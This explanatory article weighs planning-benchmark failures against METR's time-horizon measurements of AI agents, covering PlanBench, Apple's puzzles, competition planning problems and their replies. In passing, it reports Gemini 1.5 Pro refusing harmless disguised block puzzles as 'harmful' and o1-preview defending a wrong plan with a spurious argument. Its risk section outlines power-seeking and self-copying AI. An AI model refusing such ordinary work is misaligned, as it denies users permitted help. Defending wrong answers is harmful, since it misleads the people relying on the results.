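# Task time horizons and planning benchmark failures as evidence about what AI agents can do

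## What are the two kinds of evidence, and why are they set against each other?

Language models are programs that learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. They can answer questions and write code, and with suitable software they can operate a computer. Researchers have used two kinds of test to find out whether these models can pursue a goal. Some researchers set short formal puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, and check every move in the answer. Others give the models a computer and a programming job, and measure how long a job they can finish, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For several years, models kept doing poorly on the puzzles while the programming jobs they could finish got longer, and people who relied on one kind of evidence formed a very different view of AI from people who relied on the other.

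One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company Anthropic released in February 2025, turned up on both sides. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave it a version of the old river-crossing puzzle. Three clients and their three bodyguards have to cross in a boat that holds two, and no client may be near another client's bodyguard unless their own is there too. Eleven moves solve it. The model got no further than the fourth before it made an error, although it could write out long reasoning first. (This puzzle does have a solution. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out, some other starting positions in the same experiments had none.)

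A few months earlier, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had reported results for the same model on software tasks. The study was done for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. When the model could use tools and take actions, it finished about half of the tasks that take a professional 50 minutes to an hour. A typical task of that length is working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a script to do it.

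These results can both be true, just as a person can play chess badly and run a business well. They conflict only if someone adds a claim about how the puzzle and the job are connected, and most of the dispute is over that claim.

### Terms

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes planning as coming up with a course of action that leads from a starting state to a desired one. People also choose steps as they go, so it is more useful to define planning slightly more broadly, as choosing a sequence of actions, before or during acting, that one expects to reach a goal. For example, someone who orders the morning's errands so that the frozen food comes last is planning.

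In a static planning benchmark, the model receives a full description of a problem and must return a complete plan in one answer, without trying any action. It is graded on that written plan. In one prompt from PlanBench, the best-known test of this kind, the model gets a list of the actions a hand can take with coloured blocks and a description of where each block is, and must plan how to get the orange block onto the red one. GPT-4 gave a correct plan with six steps, though four would have been enough.

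An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it acts through a tool, sees the result and continues. A travel assistant that looks for a train, finds it full and tries the next one is an agent. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and loop. In a coding assistant on a laptop, the model only produces text, and the scaffold opens the files, runs the commands and passes back the error messages. METR's basic scaffold let the model run Python code and operating-system commands, and kept the running record short enough for the model to read. METR counts the scaffold as part of the agent. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" only for the model and the way people prompt it, because they think the harness often determines how long a task a system can finish.

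An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take a human. If a bookkeeping agent succeeds at half of the jobs that take a trained bookkeeper an hour, its 50% horizon is one hour, even if the agent finishes each job in three minutes. Human time also differs from plan length, which is the number of actions in a plan. Moving eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 255 moves, each of which follows from a simple rule, whereas an hour of debugging may require only a few decisions that are hard to get right.

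### Three abilities under one name

The word "planning" covers at least three abilities that are easy to confuse. For someone driving to a town for the first time, finding a complete plan in advance means working out the whole route from a map before setting off. Carrying out a known plan means following a written list of turnings without losing one's place. Replanning means finding another way when a bridge is closed. A person can have one of these abilities without another. For example, someone who is bad at reading maps may still get everywhere by watching the road signs and turning round when lost.

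PlanBench separately tests whether a model can produce a valid plan, predict the result of a given plan, and replan after an unexpected change. The scores people usually quote come from the first kind of test. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) describes testing successive models on the same 600 small block problems, each requiring a complete plan.

A model can fail to carry out a plan even when it is given one. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and there is a standard procedure for finding them. Shojaee and colleagues put that procedure in the prompt, but the model's accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of discs. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured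 pieces change places. Since the model didn't have to find a plan, it seems to have failed because it lost track of where the pieces were over a long written answer.

Software work constantly requires replanning, but most static tests barely do, since nothing happens between the question and the answer. Kwa and colleagues credit the growth in time horizons largely to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. When they sorted failed runs by cause, an older GPT-4 model had repeated the same failed action in 12 of 31, and OpenAI's later model o1 in only 2 of 32. An agent can get much better at adapting to mistakes without getting any better at writing a perfect plan in advance.

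### The sceptical argument and the reply

As a set of premises, the sceptical argument runs:

1. Language models fail simple planning tests.
2. Those tests measure an ability that long autonomous work requires.
3. So language models cannot do long autonomous work.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which combines two claims. The first is that the tests measure planning and not something else, such as the ability to write out a long list of moves. Researchers use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The second claim is that long work cannot go well without planning.

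Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also built PlanBench, has done much of the work behind the first premise. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models cannot plan or check their own plans by themselves. In their view, models that seem to plan are doing approximate retrieval, recalling something close to plans in their training text. As evidence, they point out that models do much worse when experimenters disguise the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

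They say little about the step from puzzles to agents. They find the rush to build agents concerning, because "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". That is weaker than premise 2, since an agent could get a good deal of work done and still cause unpleasant consequences. They also limit their claim to models on their own, and propose pairing a model that suggests plans with external programs that check them. A coding agent that runs its code and reads the test results arguably already has a rough version of such a checker, so the strict claim is compatible with everything METR measured.

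Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, called the Apple puzzle results "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, and wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that they cast serious doubt on whether language models alone could ever reach artificial general intelligence. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks struggle with cases unlike those they trained on. On that reading, failure at River Crossing is one symptom of a general weakness that is not specific to planning. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a related argument that planning needs an internal model of how actions change the world, and that training on text alone does not supply a good enough one.

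The counterargument is that agents built on language models do complete long tasks, so the conclusion is false and at least one premise must be false too. METR's own claims are more careful. Kwa and colleagues report that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and say that if the result carries over to real software work, AI systems will within five years automate many tasks that take a person a month. Forecasters have also relied on the trend. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of the measure, identifies the trend as the main input to the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The essay also questions whether different sorts of difficulty, such as computational and interpersonal, share a common unit of time.

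Anyone who accepts the counterargument has to say which premise fails, and there are three escapes.

The puzzle tests may measure an unnecessary skill, since nobody at work has to recite thousands of disc moves, and a programmer would write a short program to print them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models wrote such programs with very high accuracy for a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. These results are preliminary, and they don't explain the failures on River Crossing, where the eleven moves are easy to write out but hard to choose. The comment partly concedes that choosing moves can be the difficulty, since it attributes the long runs of correct Hanoi moves to each move being trivial to decide, unlike those in some shorter problems.

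Alternatively, the long tasks may need little planning. When Kambhampati and colleagues examined early claims that models could plan, they found that the successes often came from tasks with a single subgoal, or from settings where "the world is forgiving" and a wrong step only wastes time. Much programming is forgiving in this way, because a programmer can run the code, read the error and try again. A job might then take a person six hours mainly because there is a lot to read and fix, and an agent could finish it by repeatedly taking the next sensible step. A sceptic who accepts this explanation gives up the conclusion about long work but keeps nearly everything else, including the testable prediction that such agents should do badly where mistakes are permanent, or where an early choice rules out a later one without any obvious sign.

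The remaining possibility is that the failures are out of date, since Premise 1 is about particular models at a particular time. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the short block problems but under a quarter of a set that needed plans of 20 steps or more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later had trouble with River Crossing, so one model's success on blocks did not show that the failures were out of date. That depends on how newer models perform.

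A determined sceptic can reject all three and deny that agents have done long autonomous work in the first place. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* stresses that METR's tasks are tidy, isolated projects with clear success criteria. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, goes further and calls the time scale itself arbitrary. They argue that one could probably assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half right on each. This is a fair objection to treating a horizon as a claim about all tasks of a given length, but METR does not treat it that way. Its later note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) warned that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. The objection has less force against the narrower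 finding that, on one fixed collection of software tasks, newer agents finish work that older ones could not.

### Why the dispute matters for risk

Kwa and colleagues note that many AI developers have committed to tying their precautions to measured capabilities. These precautions address dangers such as systems that develop weapons on their own, or that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Such projects take many steps that depend on one another. If planning failures are the better guide to what agents can do, an agent attempting one would probably fail partway, and the more immediate danger is that someone trusts an agent with work it cannot do. But if time horizons are the better guide, a developer reassured by poor puzzle scores would introduce safeguards too late.

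Planning is also part of the theory of the risk. Carlsmith (2021) asks when AI systems might seek power over people because power would help them reach their objectives, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or scientific research, that understand what gaining power would do for them, and that engage in "agentic planning". He defines this as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His examples are planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, and working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it.

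Carlsmith's definition covers any system that comes close enough to choosing actions for their expected results that one can predict its behaviour on that basis, whatever algorithm it uses. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A model that generates a plan, for example by continuing the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan", qualifies only if it does so to choose actions that serve its own objectives. So a perfect score on PlanBench would not make a model an agentic planner, and a model that failed at River Crossing could still be one if people could best predict its conduct over a long job from the goal it was working towards. Carlsmith allows that it may be hard to tell which systems qualify. He wrote that a model like GPT-3 might engage in something like agentic planning while producing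 its text, and that the text alone might not reveal it.

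## What did planning benchmarks find that language models could not do?

Between 2022 and mid-2025, researchers found that language models often failed to write correct plans for small puzzles. The models did far worse when the same puzzle was described in unfamiliar words, and their accuracy fell towards zero as the puzzles got larger. These results apply to the models of those years, and later models have done better.

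### How PlanBench works

PlanBench takes its problems from automated planning, a branch of AI in which researchers were writing programs to find plans long before language models existed. These programs, called classical planners, read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the field's standard notation. A PDDL domain lists the kinds of facts that can be true and the possible actions. Each problem adds a starting state and a goal, both written as lists of facts.

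Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are facts the action makes true or false. In Blocksworld, the domain that most published results use, a hand moves blocks around a table. The precondition for putting down a block is that the hand is holding it. The effects are that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the hand is empty.

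One program generates a random starting state and goal for each problem, and another translates them into English using a fixed template for each fact and action. The model reads the rules, one solved example in most versions, and the new problem, then writes a plan with one action per line. Software converts the plan back into PDDL, and a validator carries out the actions in order from the starting state. The validator rejects the plan if any action's preconditions are false at that step, or if the goal is not true at the end. The model gets one attempt and no partial credit. The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which need between 2 and 16 actions.

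### A three-block task

Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it. The hand picks blocks up from the table, unstacks them from other blocks, puts them down on the table or stacks them on a clear block. This plan works:

| Action | What must be true first | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
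| Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| Put down C | The hand holds C | A, B and C are on the table |
| Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B; A and C are on the table |
| Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C; A is on the table |
| Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B is on C |
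| Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, and B is on C |

The difficulty is in the order, because a short plan has to take C off A before putting B on C. B and C are both clear at the start, so a plan can begin by picking up B and stacking it on C, which achieves half the goal in two legal actions. But if the next action is "pick up A", the validator rejects the plan. A must be clear to be picked up, and C is still on it, now with B on top.

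PlanBench also has a disguised version of Blocksworld called Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", putting down becomes "succumb" and stacking becomes "overcome". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block on top of another "craves" it. In this version, the task starts with harmony, object c craves object a, a and b are planets, and b and c are provinces. The goal is for a to crave b and for b to crave c. The correct plan is to feast c from a, succumb c, attack b, overcome b from c, attack a, and overcome a from b. The tempting plan fails at the same step as before, because a must be a province before it can be attacked.

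The prompt still gives every rule, so a person could solve the task with pencil and paper without realising that it was about blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the task to test whether models were using the stated rules or everyday knowledge associated with words like "block" and "stack".

### What models scored up to September 2024

In the 2023 results, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems, and InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, solved 6.8%. InstructGPT-3 got 77.8% right on an easier PlanBench test, in which the solved example was the same problem with its goals listed in a different order. But when given a legal list of actions and asked how the blocks would end up, it was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4. InstructGPT-3 could often copy a plan but could almost never work out what the plan did. GPT-4 scored 48.1% on replanning after an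 unexpected change, higher than its 34.3% for planning from scratch.

By September 2024 the ordinary models had improved on plain Blocksworld and hardly at all on the disguised version. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had come out about a week before Valmeekam and colleagues reported these scores:

| Test | Best ordinary model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Blocksworld, 600 problems | 62.6% (LLaMA 3.1 405B) | 97.8% |
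| Mystery Blocksworld, 600 problems | 4.3% (GPT-4) | 52.8% |
| Names replaced by random strings, 600 problems | 0% | 37.3% |
| Larger plain problems, 110 problems | not reported | 23.6% |

LLaMA 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had the best score on the plain problems, but without a solved example it got 5 of the 600 disguised problems right. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on the disguised problems because it refused to answer them, on the grounds that answering would be harmful. Small changes to the prompt moved the scores a lot, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, solved 40.1% of the plain problems without a solved example and 23% with one.

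The researchers tested whether the strange vocabulary was the obstacle by giving GPT-4 the whole translation key and suggesting that it think in terms of blocks and translate back at the end. Language models are good at translating between notations, so if vocabulary was the obstacle, GPT-4 should have come close to its score of about a third on the plain version. It reached 10%, so most of the gap remained even with the key.

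For o1-preview the disguise was a handicap, though a much smaller one. The researchers created the random strings in case the Mystery wording had found its way into o1-preview's training data. The score did drop, but the model still solved 224 problems whose vocabulary it could not have met before. (The researchers changed the format of the prompt at the same time, so the strings may not account for the whole drop.)

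Plan length was a more serious obstacle. The larger problems in the table had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions, but they were not disguised and added no new rules. Most of those o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 actions. Some of this decline may be specific to that release, because the amount of reasoning o1-preview wrote levelled off as problems got harder, and the researchers suspected a cap that could have lowered its score.

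o1-preview also had trouble recognising that a problem had no solution. The researchers took 100 ordinary problems and made each goal impossible, for example by requiring C to be on D and D to be on C. The model correctly identified 27% as impossible, wrote out a full plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan for the rest. It sometimes defended a wrong answer, in one case by arguing that A counted as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. When random strings replaced the ordinary words in the problems, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. This would matter, for example, to a security analyst who needs to establish that no sequence of steps would let an attacker into a network.

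Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the three 600-problem sets in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds on a plain problem and cost about $42 per hundred problems. The comparison shows that the models were failing at problems the planning field regarded as very easy, though it is a little unfair because Fast Downward can do nothing until someone has written the problem in PDDL.

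### Everyday planning with many constraints

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on planning a trip of three, five or seven days, a task with more everyday use than the block stacking in PlanBench. The agent had six tools for searching nearly four million records of flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay, and at most 30 steps to deliver a full itinerary. A script then checked the itinerary against the traveller's requests, such as a budget or a room that allows pets, and against eight commonsense rules that the request didn't mention. For example, the traveller must have somewhere to sleep and shouldn't eat at the same restaurant twice.

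GPT-4-Turbo, the best of five models, produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and the other four produced none. Graduate students had written a solution to every request, taking about 12 minutes on average. When the researchers chose the cities and supplied the necessary information, so that the model only had to write the plan, GPT-4-Turbo still succeeded on only 4.4%.

That score looks worse than the plans were. With the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo passed 80.6% of the individual commonsense checks, but all eight in only 15.2% of its plans. If it had passed each check independently 80.6% of the time, it would have passed all eight in about 18% of plans. So most of the drop is what one would expect when many fairly reliable choices must all be right. Xie and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that agents cannot consider several constraints together. The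 detailed results give this some support, since the model did particularly badly on two requirements that involve looking beyond a single choice. It kept within budget in 25% to 37% of plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, and met the minimum number of nights for its accommodation in 29% to 37%. The budgets were tight, however, because the researchers had reset them using the cost of the students' plans.

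Agents that had to search for themselves also failed in a simpler way. The records covered 2022, and some agents searched for other dates, got no results and repeated the search until the run ended. These agents did not use the feedback they got, whereas PlanBench's main test gives a model none. So in early 2024 the failures were not confined to tests that demand a complete plan in one answer.

### Apple's puzzles

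Reasoning models could solve small Blocksworld problems, but it was unclear how far the improvement went. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles that could be enlarged a step at a time: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and their own version of Blocksworld. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move. For two of the models, they tested both the reasoning version and an ordinary version.

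On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and wrote less. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, and the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255. In Checker Jumping, their accuracy collapsed with as few as four pieces of each colour, which take only 24 moves.

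Two details suggest this was more than an ordinary decline with difficulty. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of its allowance left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes made its first mistake earlier on a larger puzzle. It got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but went wrong before move 50 with twelve discs. The standard solution for twelve discs begins by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the ten-disc solution. A model reliably following the procedure would have done equally well on both.

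Models did no better when the prompt included a solving procedure. This is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, because that procedure determines every move. It is less striking for Checker Jumping, where the procedure was a search that tries each possible move and backs up at dead ends. Someone who follows it still has to find the solution, and doing such a search by hand is laborious. The claim that models fail even when they only need to carry out known steps therefore rests mainly on the Tower of Hanoi.

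### What survived the replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later wrote that he had intended the reply as satire (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*). Its arguments still need answering, since at least one of the faults Lawsen described was real.

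That fault was in River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing these versions, so those results are not evidence about planning. They dropped the results in a revised version of the paper and replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Even that smaller claim did not hold for every model of the time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable versions, ten times each. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, the kind of puzzle where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at its fourth move. It also reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four. That is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, and after 98 of these round trips the last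 two pairs cross together. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. The River Crossing results therefore suggest that models had trouble with puzzles that had few valid solutions, even small ones, and don't support a general collapse as puzzles grow.

Lawsen's other main argument was that models ran out of room to write the answer. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and the limit in these experiments was 64,000. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and the limit should start to matter at 12 or 13 discs. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models were choosing to cut their answers short. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

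This can explain answers that stop early, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around the fortieth or fiftieth of 255. When they reran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, without randomness in its choice of words, it collapsed at eight discs instead of nine. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested the effect of answer length more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of it took turns, performance got worse, and they often went back and forth between legal positions without finishing.

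The Tower of Hanoi collapse therefore still stands as a finding about the models of mid-2025, but whether it shows that they cannot plan is a separate question. The same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that letting a model use one would be like letting a student use software in an exam on doing integration by hand. That reply is reasonable if the purpose is to test careful work by hand. It does less to show that models cannot plan, since a model that recalls the right procedure and then loses its place has failed at execution. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) similarly accepts the collapse as a real finding, but argues that features of the experiment undermine the conclusion that the models have a built-in limit on reasoning.

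A smaller objection from Lawsen is that the prompt for the block puzzles asked for the fewest possible moves, even though the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so the prompt could have made models look weaker on that puzzle, but not on the other three.

### Were the models only retrieving plans?

Valmeekam and colleagues read the Mystery scores as evidence that ordinary language models rely on approximate retrieval from their training text. That text includes plenty about stacking blocks, so a model sometimes solves plain Blocksworld problems, but very little about objects that "crave" each other, as they do in the Mystery version. If the model were working from the rules in the prompt, changing the names would make little difference.

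The account fits the ordinary models well. It explains why LLaMA could solve most of the plain problems and almost none of the disguised ones, and why InstructGPT-3 could copy plans that it could not follow. The Apple team similarly suggested that larger versions of River Crossing are probably rare on the web, which might be why a model could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only a few in River Crossing.

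But these results don't rule out a weak ability to plan that depends heavily on familiar wording. People also find logic puzzles harder when the terms are meaningless, and nobody concludes that they were only remembering the answers to the easier ones. The size of the drop counts against this reading, since the ordinary models' scores fell below 5% on problems with at most five blocks.

The retrieval account fits reasoning models less well, as its authors acknowledge. They say o1 seems to have been trained to be an "approximate reasoner", but stress that they could only guess at how it worked. A model that merely retrieved plans could hardly have solved over a third of the problems written in random strings. The account also doesn't easily explain results on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose standard solution is very well known. The models of 2025 could write that solution as a program,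 but went wrong when they had to make the moves themselves.

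## Do those planning failures still stand in 2026?

Some of the best-known failures no longer hold. The strongest models now solve about as many competition problems as good classical planners, and replacing all the names in a problem with random strings lowers recent models' scores much less than it lowered GPT-4's. Models still often fail at tasks such as planning a trip, where they must find information themselves and satisfy many requirements at once. Other reported failures come from older models, or from a test that seems to measure counting more than planning.

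### Competition problems

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports the most demanding recent test of complete written plans. It first appeared in November 2025, and a 2026 revision added newer models. The test uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where researchers' planning programs compete. The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 for each domain, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Many are far larger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's main set.

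Each model received the problem in PDDL, along with a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools. A validator checked every step of its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Problems solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 |
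| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |

GPT-5 came out less than four months after GPT-4.1 in 2025. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and reasoning before answering probably explains much of the jump from 20 to 205.

Several of the valid plans had more than 500 steps, far more than o1-preview could usually manage. A model that made an error at one step in a hundred would complete 500 steps without an error less than 1% of the time, so these models must have been much more reliable than that on the problems they solved.

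The near-tie between GPT-5 and LAMA hides large differences between domains:

| Domain | Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
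| Rovers | Collect samples and images with several rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 solved 50 more problems than LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner combined, but 49 fewer across five other domains. Without Childsnack and Spanner, LAMA would have won 171 to 122. Those two domains have fairly simple solutions that work for problems of any size. In Spanner, picking up every spanner on the way to the gate is enough. A model that uses this strategy can write the plan directly, while a general-purpose planner may search through a huge number of combinations.

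Sokoban has no such shortcut. The player can push boxes but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the problem impossible. A sceptic would expect models to do badly on a task like this. GPT-5 solved a third of the Sokoban problems, while LAMA solved fewer than half. GPT-5 did worse relative to LAMA on Rovers, perhaps because planning there involves keeping track of many vehicles, samples and cameras.

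The models also used far more computing power. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics-processor memory. A classical planner is therefore the better first choice for a problem already written in PDDL. This difference is little evidence about whether the models can plan, but it affects whether anyone would use them this way.

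### What the disguised problems show now

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the problems with a random string. GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek R1's from 157 to 93, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 155 to 146. LAMA's total did not change. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop but still kept more than half of its score, whereas GPT-4 had lost most of its score on small Blocksworld problems.

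Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones, 28 compared with 21. With one attempt per problem, some of that difference could be luck. The model also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised problems it solved, and the extra reasoning may have made up for the missing names.

The reasoning traces complicate this result because they show models recognising disguised domains. A model can infer from the rules alone that a set of random strings describes a hand moving blocks, and then treat the problem as Blocksworld. Random names therefore don't guarantee that a problem is unfamiliar, and retrieval remains a possible explanation because the model can use whatever it remembers about the domain.

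But recognition can't fully explain the results. When random strings replace the names, a model can identify the domain only by working out what the actions do, which is part of what the renaming was meant to test. It then has to plan for an arrangement it has almost certainly never seen, and write the plan using those strings. Memory might supply a general strategy, but not the several hundred particular moves. Knowing the domain also doesn't guarantee success, since GPT-5 failed 24 of the 45 Blocksworld problems with the original names. A cleaner test would use newly invented domains with rules unlike those of any familiar puzzle.

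### Finding a plan and finding the best plan

In this study, any valid plan counted as a success, however long. Researchers call this satisficing planning. Optimal planning requires a plan with the fewest actions or the lowest total cost, and success at satisficing planning doesn't show that a system can do this.

Blocksworld has a simple strategy that always works, and models can use it: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block and never requires choosing between options. The plan is often longer than necessary, but the validator accepts it.

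Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. The simple strategy takes eight actions. A shorter plan takes six: put A on the table, move C straight onto B, and then move A onto D. At the start, each block is sitting on the other's destination, so one of them has to go on the table first. In a larger problem, many such conflicts can overlap, and putting one block aside may free several others. Finding the shortest plan means finding the best set of blocks to put aside, and a choice that looks good for one stack may add actions elsewhere.

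Proof is harder too, because to show that a valid plan is the shortest, one also has to rule out every shorter plan.

The difference lies in particular domains, not in the worst case over all domains. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) points out that even finding a non-optimal plan is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Many everyday domains are much easier if the plan doesn't have to be the best one.

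### Current models on PlanBench

PlanBench itself now gives very different pictures of two current models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, developed a system that combines language models with a classical planner, and compared it with the same models working alone. Their 2026 results for the models alone, averaged over three runs of 50 problems each, were:

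| PlanBench test | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving crates between sites) | 21.3% | 99.2% |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 49.3% | 96.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 97.0% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3% | 97.5% |

If the Gemini scores are right, a small, fast model has nearly mastered the test on which the best ordinary model scored 4.3% in 2024. GPT-5.4 can probably do better than its low scores suggest, because GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model from the same company, averaged 76.6% on the same four tests. GPT-5.4 may have scored low because it ran with little or no reasoning, but the paper does not state the setting.

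The 97% is also less reliable than a validator's score would be, because La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each answer matched a reference plan instead of running the plan through a validator. When GPT-5-mini judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores on these tests varied by 6 to 10 percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between 7% and 97%. The researchers warn that a judge may be unable to solve the problem it is grading.

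They found a different fault in a trip-planning test from Google, on which GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%. The official answers count a day of travel as a day spent in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini lost marks because they counted it only for the city of departure, which is a reasonable reading of the question. GPT-5.4's low score may have the same cause.

When GPT-5.4 wrote the problems in PDDL and a classical planner searched for the solutions, it scored 90% on Depots and 100% on the other three PlanBench tests. This supports the kind of pairing that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed. Adding the planner made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, whose scores without it left little room for improvement.

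### ACPBench Hard

Some of the lowest recent scores come from a benchmark that Kokel and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It breaks planning into eight smaller tasks that a classical planner does routinely, such as listing every action that is currently legal, predicting an action's effects, or naming an action that can never become possible. It has 1,040 questions from 13 domains, and software grades the answers.

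The best overall model, o1-preview, scored 89% on predicting effects, but only 44% on listing the legal actions and 12% on naming an action that can never become possible. The researchers conclude that even current frontier models are still far from reasoning reliably about planning.

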